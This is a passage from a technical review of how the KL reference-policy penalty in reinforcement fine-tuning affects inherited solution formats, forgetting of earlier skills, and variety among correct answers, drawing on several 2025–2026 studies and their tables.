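Zhao and colleagues think the discrepancy probably arises because their GRPO recipe puts the penalty in the loss, while their PPO recipe puts it in the reward. They did not test this by moving the penalty in either algorithm. Other differences between the recipes could also explain the discrepancy, since GRPO has no critic and scales the reward within each group of answers.

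The published results don't include the realised KL for either algorithm, so we can't tell which of two explanations is right. If the GRPO run at 0.01 ended much further from the reference policy than the PPO run did, its penalty was weaker in practice, and a larger β might have preserved some prose. If both runs ended at a similar distance, GRPO changed the policy in different ways from PPO.

The GRPO result agrees with the simulations by Li and colleagues, where equally good answers usually disappeared under GRPO at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The result is also compatible with stronger penalties working. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients up to 0.3 with a GRPO variant and found that the penalty could preserve considerable variety, though this depended strongly on the task.

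The claim that the penalty preserved prose solutions holds for this PPO recipe at β = 0.01, but not for every recipe with that coefficient.

### Expert iteration changed the formats slowly

Zhao and colleagues also tried *expert iteration*, which has no reference-policy penalty. A model generates 64 solutions to each problem, and a program removes the wrong and duplicate ones. The original pretrained model then learns to imitate the remaining solutions. The resulting model generates the next set, but supervised training always restarts from the original model.

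After three rounds of expert iteration on the 150M model with all three sets, TinyGSM's share had grown only modestly and no format dominated. Accuracy was also lower than with PPO. One model that reached almost 60% on GSM8K after PPO was still below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Two rounds on 1B models shifted the outputs slightly towards prose, in the same direction as PPO at that size.

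Minority formats thus survived without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarting from the original model preserved them. The restart might partly keep the model close to the original, because a short round of supervised training may not fully overwrite the original model's behaviour.

But even without that effect, three rounds would not have changed the formats very much. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast formats change under a similar method, which also trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. (Malach is an author of both papers.) Their task was to find the parity of a string of bits. Some training examples gave only the answer (the short format), and others included the steps (the long format). The models learned to answer correctly every time in the long format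 but could only guess in the short one, where they were right half the time.

Keeping only correct answers therefore doubles the odds of the long format in each round, so a share of 25% becomes 40%, then 57%, then 73%. In general, each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two formats' success rates, provided the model reproduces the filtered answers faithfully.

If a hypothetical model writes half its solutions in each of two formats, with success rates of 60% and 40%, that rule multiplies the better format's odds by 1.5 per round. After three rounds, the better format's share has risen to 77%, and the other format still accounts for 23%. Removing duplicates would slow this shift if the better format tends to produce the same program repeatedly, because copies would count only once. TinyGSM's code is rigid, so it could well repeat programs in this way.

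Expert iteration is therefore a poor substitute for a PPO run at β = 0. It differs from PPO in the number of updates, the treatment of wrong answers and the restart, and any of these could explain why the minority formats lasted longer.

### How much three coefficients can establish

The comparison establishes that the penalty affected the outcome for PPO on 150M models. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the minority format, with similar results in three pretraining mixtures. A reward that favoured prose could not explain this effect.

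It is unknown whether retention increases gradually between KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 or appears suddenly somewhere in that range, and there are no runs above 0.01. Zhao and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. The agreement between mixtures makes an accident less likely, but GRPO's abrupt change of direction suggests that seeds could matter. The study has no coefficient comparison at 1B, so it doesn't show whether a larger model's minority formats would respond the same way.

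The format counts may also exaggerate the takeover. Zhao and colleagues measured pass@1 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the format counts come from the same answers, a format could keep a sizeable probability on every problem and still be absent from the count. Tsilivis and colleagues saw this in parity models trained on data with 25% long solutions. The models wrote long solutions about a quarter of the time when sampled at random, but only short ones with greedy decoding. But Zhao and colleagues measured pass@64 with random sampling, and its fall at β = 0.001 suggests that some of the narrowing was real.

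### Follow-up studies

Later studies of inherited formats and strategies have mostly varied the starting model or the reward and left β alone.

In an experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, the reward favoured a format that was rare in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which included the reasoning, and the model at first wrote mostly short answers. GRPO then made long solutions the norm, because they were more likely to be correct, and quickly raised accuracy to that of a model whose training examples had all included reasoning. As training continued, the solutions grew longer still and stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples, so the fine-tuning mixture does not explain all of the model's final behaviour.

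A format also has to appear in the samples before the reward can favour it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note that Zhao's team and others had described which behaviours reinforcement learning amplifies without explaining why. To investigate, they used supervised training to make models more or less likely to quote a particular film line, then began reinforcement learning with a reward only for the complete line. Models trained to produce the line soon did so reliably, and those trained not to produce it never did. Among models without this supervised training, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5% and made little progress for 40 steps before succeeding, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed. A dominant format may therefore survive because other formats are too rare to be sampled, even if they would earn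 more reward.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds a milder narrowing in a much larger model, Qwen3-14B. It compares 16 answers per question from before reinforcement learning on mathematics with 16 from after, for 240 questions. The average number of distinct solution strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether each of these strategies was new or just rare in the original model.

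Changing the reward is another way to separate the explanations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B used code less often in its reasoning on logic puzzles after training that rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only the answer's format, or giving rewards at random, had no significant effect on how often it used code. In this case, code use seems to survive unless the reward puts pressure on it.

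That interpretation assumes that random rewards are neutral, which researchers dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that clipping amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. If so, an inherited format can spread at β = 0 even when the reward contains no information about it. Critics reply that the bias from clipping is too small to do this, or that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems in pretraining. The competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and the review leaves the question open.

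## Skills kept from earlier tasks

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Reinforcement fine-tuning tends to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning. The reference-policy penalty is a plausible explanation, because many reinforcement recipes include it and supervised recipes normally don't. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* by removing the penalty. Most of the old skills survived, with one large exception.

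### Seven tasks in sequence

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model that handles images and text, on seven sets of questions about images. They trained it on one set at a time, in the order of the table below, and never reused data from earlier tasks. The reinforcement runs used GRPO with groups of eight responses. A correct answer earned a reward of 0.9, and using the required format for the reasoning and answer earned another 0.1. One run set the KL coefficient β to 0.01, and another had no KL penalty.

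Accuracy on each task after the whole sequence, in percent:

| Task | Original model | Supervised | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| VizWiz (questions from visually impaired people) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| GQA (objects and spatial relations) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
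| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Super-CLEVR (synthetic scenes) | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Average | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The model had the most time to forget the first four tasks, and on those the two GRPO runs differ by at most 0.2 points. Under supervised training, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 95.2% to 76.1% as the model learned the other six tasks. With GRPO and the penalty, it fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%.

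Lai and colleagues also report a forgetting measure, the average difference between a task's final accuracy and its best accuracy at any point in the sequence. It is −10.4 points for supervised training and −2.3 for GRPO with the penalty. They don't report it for the run without the penalty, so the comparison between the runs with and without the penalty relies on final accuracies, which depend on both how well the model learned a task and how much it later lost. But the two runs' final accuracies are so close on four tasks that it is unlikely one forgot much more than the other.

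The gap between GRPO and supervised training is harder to interpret because the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher and learned some tasks, notably PathVQA, much better. Training that changes a model less is also likely to make it forget less.

A more basic limitation is that the only nonzero coefficient tested was 0.01, and the results don't include the realised KL. If both GRPO runs ended equally far from the reference policy, the penalty was too weak for removing it to matter, and a stronger one might have reduced the remaining 2.3 points of forgetting. This is plausible because in the pretraining experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GRPO lost the minority format at 0.01 just as it did at 0.001.

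### Restarts in the runs without a penalty

Without the penalty, training became unstable in the later tasks. For each of the last three, Lai and colleagues had to restart more than once from the preceding task's checkpoint before a run converged. The last column of the table therefore describes a model built only from runs that converged, and it doesn't show whether the failed runs also destroyed old skills.

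This affects every row of the column, including the tasks that needed no restart, because all seven scores come from the same final model. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises optimisation and does little to prevent forgetting directly, which is a reasonable reading of the successful runs. But the distinction is of little use to a team that can't restart failed runs, because a collapsed run would probably lose the old skills too.

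Each result also comes from a single run. Differences of half a point in the average could easily be noise, in either direction.

### Hallucination when the model reasons first

Lai and colleagues also tested the final models on three general benchmarks not used in training: MMMU (college-level questions with images), MMLU-Pro (difficult academic questions in text) and POPE, which measures how often a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. They tested each model twice, instructing it once to reason before answering and once to answer directly.

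| Benchmark | Original model | Supervised | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

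On POPE with reasoning, the model trained without the penalty scored 12.4 points below the original model and 14.3 below the model trained with it. It scored even lower than the supervised model, which had forgotten far more on the other benchmarks. But when it answered directly, it scored 5.4 points above the original, so it could still tell what was in the picture and went wrong only when it wrote out its reasoning first.

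MMLU-Pro shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Without the penalty, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with reasoning and rose by 2.3 points with direct answers. Accuracy on MMMU changed almost not at all in either case.

One possible explanation is that both GRPO runs trained with reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. The penalty was therefore the only term in the objective that discouraged the reasoning text from drifting, and it may have preserved accurate descriptions of images in that text.

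The instability could also be responsible. A model that nearly collapsed several times may have been damaged in a way that happens to affect its reasoning. Testing the checkpoint from after the fourth task, before the restarts began, would help separate the two explanations. If POPE accuracy had already fallen by then, the restarts would not be the cause.

The penalty was not enough to protect general skills in every case. When Lai and colleagues also trained models with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with the penalty coefficient β at 0.01, accuracy on MMLU-Pro with reasoning fell from 47.5% to 35.4%. So the good results with GRPO depend on something besides β.

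### The new reward doesn't apply to the old skill

Training contains no ScienceQA questions once the model has moved on to GQA, so a model that could no longer answer any of them would earn the same reward. The survival of ScienceQA skills at β = 0 is therefore not a sign that the reward favours them.

The solution formats in the previous section were alternative answers to the same problem, so training could reward one over another. But the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, and prompts outside the training data have no reward to put into it. The penalty has the same limitation, because implementations normally compute it on the responses sampled in training. During GQA training, the penalty limits changes in the answers to GQA questions but doesn't directly constrain the answers to ScienceQA questions.

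Old skills can still change because the network uses the same parameters for all its answers. An update that improves answers about spatial relations may also change answers about school science. When an old skill survives without a reference-policy penalty, the simplest description is that training did not change it.

Reading text in a photo is useful in both TextVQA and VizWiz, so the reward for the second task may help maintain what the model learned in the first. The GRPO model trained with the KL penalty also gained about two points on MMMU without training on it, so some abilities evidently transfer. We can't tell from accuracy on an old task how much of the retained skill comes from such overlap.

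What needs explaining, then, is why reinforcement learning has smaller side effects than supervised training, even without a penalty.

### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it finds solutions close to the model it started from. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding. They set the KL coefficient, β, to zero in all of their reinforcement learning runs on language models.

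They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, to avoid comparing a model that had learned a lot with one that had learned little. As the new skill improved, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell further with supervised training. This answers the objection about PathVQA, at least for these three tasks, and the reference-policy penalty can't have caused the difference because the training didn't use one.

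Shenfeld and colleagues then found that, of the quantities they tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task best predicted forgetting under both methods. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. In a small test network, changes in the weights and internal activations were poorer predictors. The divergence is KL(original || trained), which reverses the direction used in the usual penalty, although the usual direction did almost as well in the small network.

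Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test more directly whether distance causes forgetting. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only on whether digits were odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were equally correct. Supervised training on an arbitrary correct labelling made the network forget clothing faster than reinforcement learning did. But when they trained it on the correct labelling closest to its original predictions, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

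This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting. It usually leaves a model closer to its starting point than supervised training does, but supervised training can also keep a model close with examples chosen for that purpose. In another run, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second model on the outputs of one that had already been through reinforcement learning, and the second model performed as well as the first on both the new task and the old one.

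### Why on-policy training stays close

Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from responses it has just generated. Such training can reinforce only answers the model already produces reasonably often, which limits how much the model changes.

In the earlier example, the original model gives two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. Removing the wrong answer and keeping the other two in proportion gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. Even if training collapses onto the more common correct answer, the divergence is only −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. A supervised dataset might instead contain a third correct answer, worded in a way that the original model would produce once in a thousand attempts. A model that learned to give only this answer would be correct every time, like the other two, but its divergence would be 6.9 nats.

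Two features of reinforcement learning could be responsible for the smaller movement, since it uses the model's own samples and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them by comparing four training objectives on the chemistry task:

- GRPO uses the model's own samples and pushes down the wrong ones.
- A simpler method, "1–0 Reinforce", also uses the model's own samples but learns only from the correct ones.
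- Supervised training uses correct answers from an outside source.
- SimPO uses outside answers and also learns from wrong ones.

The first two methods preserved the old skills about equally well, and SimPO behaved much like supervised training. So it mattered whether the samples came from the model itself, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

They also prove that, for pass/fail rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one. If the network can represent the filtered model from the theory section, that model is the closest correct policy, and training reaches it without any penalty. The proof assumes that the policy meets restrictions that neural networks generally don't satisfy. It also assumes that each update fits the policy almost completely to its current correct samples before drawing new ones, with errors that add up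 to a finite total. Ordinary gradient steps need not behave this way, as the worked example at β = 0 showed. The proof therefore supports the general tendency to stay close to the starting policy, but real training can end further from it than the theorem suggests.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. According to Lai and colleagues, the paper attributes the difference to on-policy data and also doesn't consider the KL penalty the main cause.

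A later theoretical paper builds on their simplified model of forgetting but supports a different point. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat a model's output as a mixture, with a share w of old behaviour and 1 − w of new behaviour. If the two kinds of output don't overlap, supervised training on new data alone has the loss

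log( 1/(1 − w) ) + a term that doesn't depend on w.

This loss is smallest at w = 0, so the old behaviour disappears even if the model had learned it perfectly. For reinforcement learning, they analyse a loss that measures the divergence from a target distribution in which the old behaviour has a share α. The part that depends on w is

w·log(w/α) + (1 − w)·log( (1 − w)/(1 − α) ),

which is smallest at w = α, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share.

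The second loss preserves the old behaviour because the target contains it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe this loss as a model of reinforcement learning with KL regularisation, where the reference policy supplies the old part of the target, so it doesn't explain why skills survive at β = 0. They also analyse TTT-Discover, a recent method whose objective favours the highest-reward behaviour. With that method, the old behaviour can disappear if the KL term is too weak, so the penalty is what preserves it.

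### Prompts on which every response scores the same

Lai and colleagues propose another explanation. When all eight responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. This happens on prompts the model has mastered and on prompts it can't solve. Supervised training still pushes the model towards the example answer on both kinds of prompt.

Groups in which all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, can be common. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 66% of groups. If it is correct only 2% of the time, all eight are wrong in 85% of groups. Only questions of intermediate difficulty produce updates most of the time.

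To test the idea, Lai and colleagues divided training prompts into easy ones, which the original model solved at least once in several attempts, and hard ones, which it never solved. Training was stable on the easy prompts, but on the hard ones accuracy improved at first and then declined. The experiment measured accuracy during training, not the loss of older skills. The decline also doesn't quite fit their account, since prompts that produce no update can't cause damage.

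The format reward may explain the decline. If all eight answers are wrong but one also breaks the format, the rewards differ by 0.1. GRPO then divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes the update as large as if seven answers had been right and one wrong. Hard prompts could therefore have trained the model strongly on formatting alone.

In a second experiment, which is closer to the question, Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model never solved before starting training on each task, leaving between 37% and 81% of each task's data. Forgetting worsened from −2.3 to −4.5 points and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%, which suggests that the removed prompts had some effect. Some of them would probably have become solvable later, so the filter also discarded useful data. In a smaller comparison on the last two tasks, the filtered data caused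 less forgetting than a random selection of the same size (−0.31 against −0.80). The choice of prompts seems to matter, but the results don't show that the absence of updates protects old skills.

The 1–0 Reinforce result also counts against this account, though not decisively. That method updates the model even when every response in a group is correct, yet it caused no more forgetting than GRPO. But the updates from these all-correct groups cancel on average, so they may do little harm.

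### Small effects in visual learning

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ablation in a setting where GRPO forgets much more. They taught Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 classes of images in ten stages, 20 per stage, with five examples of each class. They also taught the 7B version to detect 80 kinds of object in five stages.

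In image recognition, accuracy on earlier classes fell from its best level by an average of 20.0 points under GRPO with the KL penalty, 22.9 under GRPO without it and 39.8 under supervised training. In object detection, average precision fell by 6.7 points with the penalty, 8.2 without it and 13.4 under supervised training. Removing the penalty therefore reduced GRPO's advantage over supervised training by about 14% in recognition and 22% in detection.

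Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But when Lou and colleagues repeated both comparisons with an improved version of GRPO, forgetting was again slightly higher without the penalty. Because this happened in all four comparisons, the penalty probably reduces forgetting a little.

They also found that distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage matters a great deal, even though the penalty has a small effect. In a pilot experiment, they looked at groups in which every response earned full reward. Such groups normally produce no update from the reward, but taking the reward away from some of the responses creates one. The model forgot less when they took it away from responses that had drifted further than average from the earlier policy, and more when they took it away from those that had drifted less.

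Lou and colleagues added a *retention reward* to GRPO. The reward is 0.5·exp(−20·d), where d is how much more probable the response has become since the previous stage, measured as an average log-ratio per token (with negative values set to zero). A response that has become no more probable (d = 0) earns an extra 0.5, and one with d = 0.05 earns about 0.18. The added reward reduced forgetting from 20.0 to 8.4 points in image recognition and from 6.7 to 2.6 points in detection.

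The retention reward is much more effective than the standard penalty, though both discourage drift. Lou and colleagues point out that the retention reward changes which responses GRPO reinforces within a group, while the standard penalty is a separate term in the loss. Their strengths are also not comparable, because when all the task rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in the retention reward. Lou and colleagues did not match the realised KL, and neither did Zhao when comparing PPO and GRPO, so the retention reward's advantage could come from greater strength as well as from where the term enters.

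The amount of forgetting also depended on the reference policy. With both of their improvements to GRPO in place, forgetting in image recognition was 4.7 points when they measured drift from the policy at the end of the previous stage, 7.2 with the policy from the end of the first stage, and 9.4 with the original pretrained model. The original model had never learned the earlier classes, so keeping the policy close to it is a poor way to preserve them. Lai and colleagues don't specify whether their penalty used the original model throughout or a new reference for each task. If it used the original, there is little reason to expect that it protected skills the model learned along the way.

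### A penalty on the old task's prompts

The penalty had a much larger effect in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps, then on general chat for 600 or 800 steps, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. During chat training, they applied the penalty only to 512 stored mathematics prompts.

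This is a form of rehearsal. The model keeps answering old mathematics problems, and the penalty pulls those answers towards the ones it gave before chat training. In the other experiments, the penalty could affect old skills only through the parameters they share with the new task.

The researchers tested the usual penalty and two alternatives. The first alternative uses the reverse direction, KL(reference || policy). The second, their own method CoKL, also uses the reverse direction but compares only the two models' correct answers. CoKL is meant to preserve the mixture of correct answers without keeping the model's error rate at its old level. The table shows the percentage of the loss in mathematics skill that each penalty prevented, averaged over three tests. A score of 100 means no loss, and 0 means the same loss as without a penalty.

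| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual direction, β = 0.001 | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Reverse direction, β = 1 | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| CoKL, β = 1 | 72 | 75 | 46 |

Most of these penalties prevented between a quarter and three quarters of the loss. With CoKL on the 1.7B model, lowering the coefficient β from 1 to 0.1 made the model retain less of its skill in mathematics, and raising it to 10 hindered learning in chat. We would expect this pattern if the penalty maintains the skill.

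The −340 means that, on the 4B model, the usual penalty led to a loss more than four times as large as no penalty did, so a penalty cannot be assumed to protect earlier skills. The coefficient came from a sweep of just three values (0.001, 0.01 and 1) on the 1.7B model, where the smallest did best. The selection criterion was average performance on mathematics and chat, so the chosen value was not necessarily the best for retention. The relative scale also exaggerates results when the unpenalised model lost little.

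For the same reason, the zeros in the table could reflect either a large or a small loss of mathematical ability in the models trained without a penalty, so they don't directly contradict the stable scores in Lai's experiment.

Several other differences could contribute to the contrast. The new reward in the Meituan study came from a learned reward model, whereas Lai's came from checking answers. The Meituan study's models were also smaller and worked only with text, and chat differs more from mathematics than one set of image questions does from another. But the most direct difference is where the penalty was applied. Repeating Lai's sequence with a penalty on a few hundred stored ScienceQA questions would show whether this also matters in Lai's setting.

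## Variety among correct answers

Many problems have several correct answers, and a pretrained language model often gives different ones when asked repeatedly. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it tends to repeat one of them. A pass/fail reward is the same for every correct answer, so it favours neither variety nor repetition. In practice, variety falls as the KL coefficient β falls, although in theory variety should be the same at every β above zero, because the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. Theory leaves those proportions undetermined only when β is zero.

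Researchers first noticed the loss of variety in RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF can make a model's outputs less diverse. In theory, this can happen because a learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, and a low β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. A pass/fail reward gives every correct answer the same score, so a loss of variety in RLVR needs another explanation.

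### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

The main evidence comes from a sweep over six KL coefficients by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues at Princeton University, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They needed a measure of variety that doesn't depend on accuracy. Counting the distinct correct answers in eight attempts wouldn't work, because a model that is right more often will usually produce more of them.

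Their measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions. If a share q_c of the correct responses gives solution c, then

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

PCMD is 0 when every correct response gives the same solution and 1 − 1/m when m solutions are equally common. Three solutions with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.34. The effective number of solutions is 1/(1 − PCMD), which is about 1.5 in this case.

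The benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem. For each kind, a program checks the response and identifies which solution it gives, so rewording an answer doesn't count as variety. The last column of the table shows the diversity that remained when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, without a reference-policy penalty.

| Domain | Task | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions per problem (mean) | PCMD after training, no penalty |
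|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no neighbours match | The colours chosen | 6.3 | 0.003 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 | 0.017 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 | 0.000 |
| MathIR | Solve a linear equation by choosing steps from a menu | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5 | 0.000 |
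| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 | 0.000 |

Larger models lost less variety. The number of solutions beyond the first that eight attempts produced fell by 98–99% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 42–72% in two models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The sweep over β covers only the smallest model, where the penalty could preserve the most variety.

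### Six coefficients

The sweep used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Each run made 3,072 updates on 384 problems, with 16 responses per problem, and the tests used 128 other problems. The reference policy was the initial model, and the KL coefficient β was 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

The researchers also compared the penalty with their own method, *replay*. Whenever the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, replay stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Later updates train the model on the stored examples with equal weight, however often each solution appeared.

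The paper gives scores for individual domains at β = 0.3 and plots the whole sweep as an average over three domains. On that average, diversity rises with β and pass@8 (the share of problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts) falls. The two domains with detailed figures are very different:

| Training | PantryPlan PCMD | PantryPlan pass@8 | MathIR PCMD | MathIR pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
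| No penalty | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.460 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

(The pass@8 scores without a penalty are averages of only two seeds, from a separate comparison.)

In PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved all of the initial policy's diversity (0.91) and gave the highest pass@8. In MathIR, the strongest penalty more than halved pass@8 and left an effective number of solutions of only about 1.1. The penalty did better than replay in Python factors, where the initial model gave varied answers. In graph colouring, none of the six coefficients matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety.

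d'Aliberti and colleagues explain the contrast by the source of the variety. The penalty can preserve only the solutions that the reference policy already gives, while replay also preserves those that the model discovers during training. This explains why the penalty does well in PantryPlan, but not why MathIR lost so much accuracy.

### Is the variety in PantryPlan worth keeping?

A PantryPlan answer is a string of six binary digits, one for each ingredient, so there are 64 possible answers. On average, 18 of them are valid. A model that chose a string at random would be right 28% of the time. Given eight attempts at each problem, it would solve between 77% and 93% of them, depending on how much the number of valid answers varies from problem to problem. Its PCMD would be between 0.91 and 0.945.

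The scores at β = 0.3 are inside both ranges. The initial policy's diversity is also about what random guessing would produce. The penalty may therefore have preserved a tendency to guess, and guessing scores well on pass@8 when more than a quarter of all possible answers are right. Without the penalty, the model nearly always gave the same solution when it was right, so extra attempts helped much less. It could still have been more accurate on a single attempt than the penalised model. Single-response accuracy at each coefficient would show whether it was.

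The formula for the optimal policy also suggests that the run at 0.3 had not learned much. At that coefficient, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), a factor of about 28. A success rate of 28% would rise to 92%, and even on a problem with only eight valid answers it would rise from 12.5% to 80%. Pass@8 would then be almost perfect, far above the measured 0.825. The tests used new problems, so poor generalisation could explain part of the shortfall, but a policy that had barely changed would give the same result.

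Diversity rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.931, but training probably didn't make the model more varied. A problem counts towards PCMD only if the model gives at least two correct responses to it, so the set of problems being scored can change during training.

### Why accuracy suffered in MathIR

A strong penalty lowers the achievable success rate most where the reference policy is rarely right. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy raises a 10% success rate to 76%, but a 1% rate only to 22% and a 0.1% rate only to 2.7%. A model that is right 2.7% of the time has a pass@8 of about 0.20, close to the measured 0.207. So MathIR's score is what we would expect if the initial model solved these problems about once in a thousand attempts. If the initial model's success rate was higher, slow training must also have contributed to the low score.

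By the same formula, weaker penalties should reduce accuracy very little. At β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of 22,000, enough to raise a success rate from 0.1% to 96%. A recipe that needs a coefficient of 0.3 to preserve variety therefore loses accuracy that a perfectly trained policy at 0.1 would keep.

The penalty applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones, and a single coefficient for all prompts cannot preserve a good spread of answers on one problem while allowing large changes on another. *Reasoning Portability* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the coefficient by prompt. They trained a vision-language model on three tasks in sequence, using the policy from the end of the previous task as the reference. If that policy's confidence in its own reasoning on a prompt was at least 0.7, the prompt kept the full β of 0.15. Otherwise, they multiplied β by the confidence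 score, with a minimum of a fifth of the full value. Final accuracy across the tasks was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO. This supports matching the penalty to the prompt to retain skills across tasks, but it is not direct evidence that doing so preserves variety.

### How the variety disappears

The penalty here works against a tendency of the training process, not against the reward, as it does with the solution formats inherited from pretraining. d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse this tendency in a model with one adjustable score (a logit) per solution. The solution that starts out most common eventually replaces the others, as in the table example from the theory section.

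The analysis also shows why a rare solution seldom recovers. Its chance of appearing in a group of responses and the average size of the change the reward makes to its score are both at most a constant multiple of its probability, so both go to zero as that probability does.

The same calculation for the KL penalty shows why a small coefficient may not help. If a solution has probability p now and q under the reference policy, the penalty pushes its score upwards by

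β·p·( log(q/p) + KL(policy || reference) ).

The logarithm grows as p falls, but the factor p shrinks much faster. If a solution starts at 10% and all the other answers keep their relative proportions, the push is about 0.036β when the solution has fallen to 5%, 0.005β at 0.1%, and 0.0001β at 0.001%. The penalty can therefore hold back an early decline but has almost no effect once the solution has nearly disappeared. Under the reverse penalty, KL(reference || policy), the push is β·(q − p), which approaches β·q instead of zero as p approaches zero. In practice, however, an estimate from the policy's own samples can capture this push only if the solution appears in one of them.

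Replay avoids this problem because it trains on stored examples. With k stored solutions, the push on each is proportional to 1/k − p, where p is the solution's current probability, so the rarest solutions get the strongest push. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that under this simplified model no solution in a fixed store can vanish. In their experiments, replaying only the first correct solution to each problem gave an average PCMD of 0.218, compared with 0.004 without replay and 0.372 with the full version. More than half of the benefit therefore came from replaying one past success per problem, without balancing several solutions.

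On the Python problems, variety collapsed completely in all five runs without a penalty. At the start, eight responses contained 7.99 different texts on average, but later the model repeated a single text for each problem. Only 1.5% of groups across training contained both correct and incorrect responses, so the other 98.5% produced no update from the reward.

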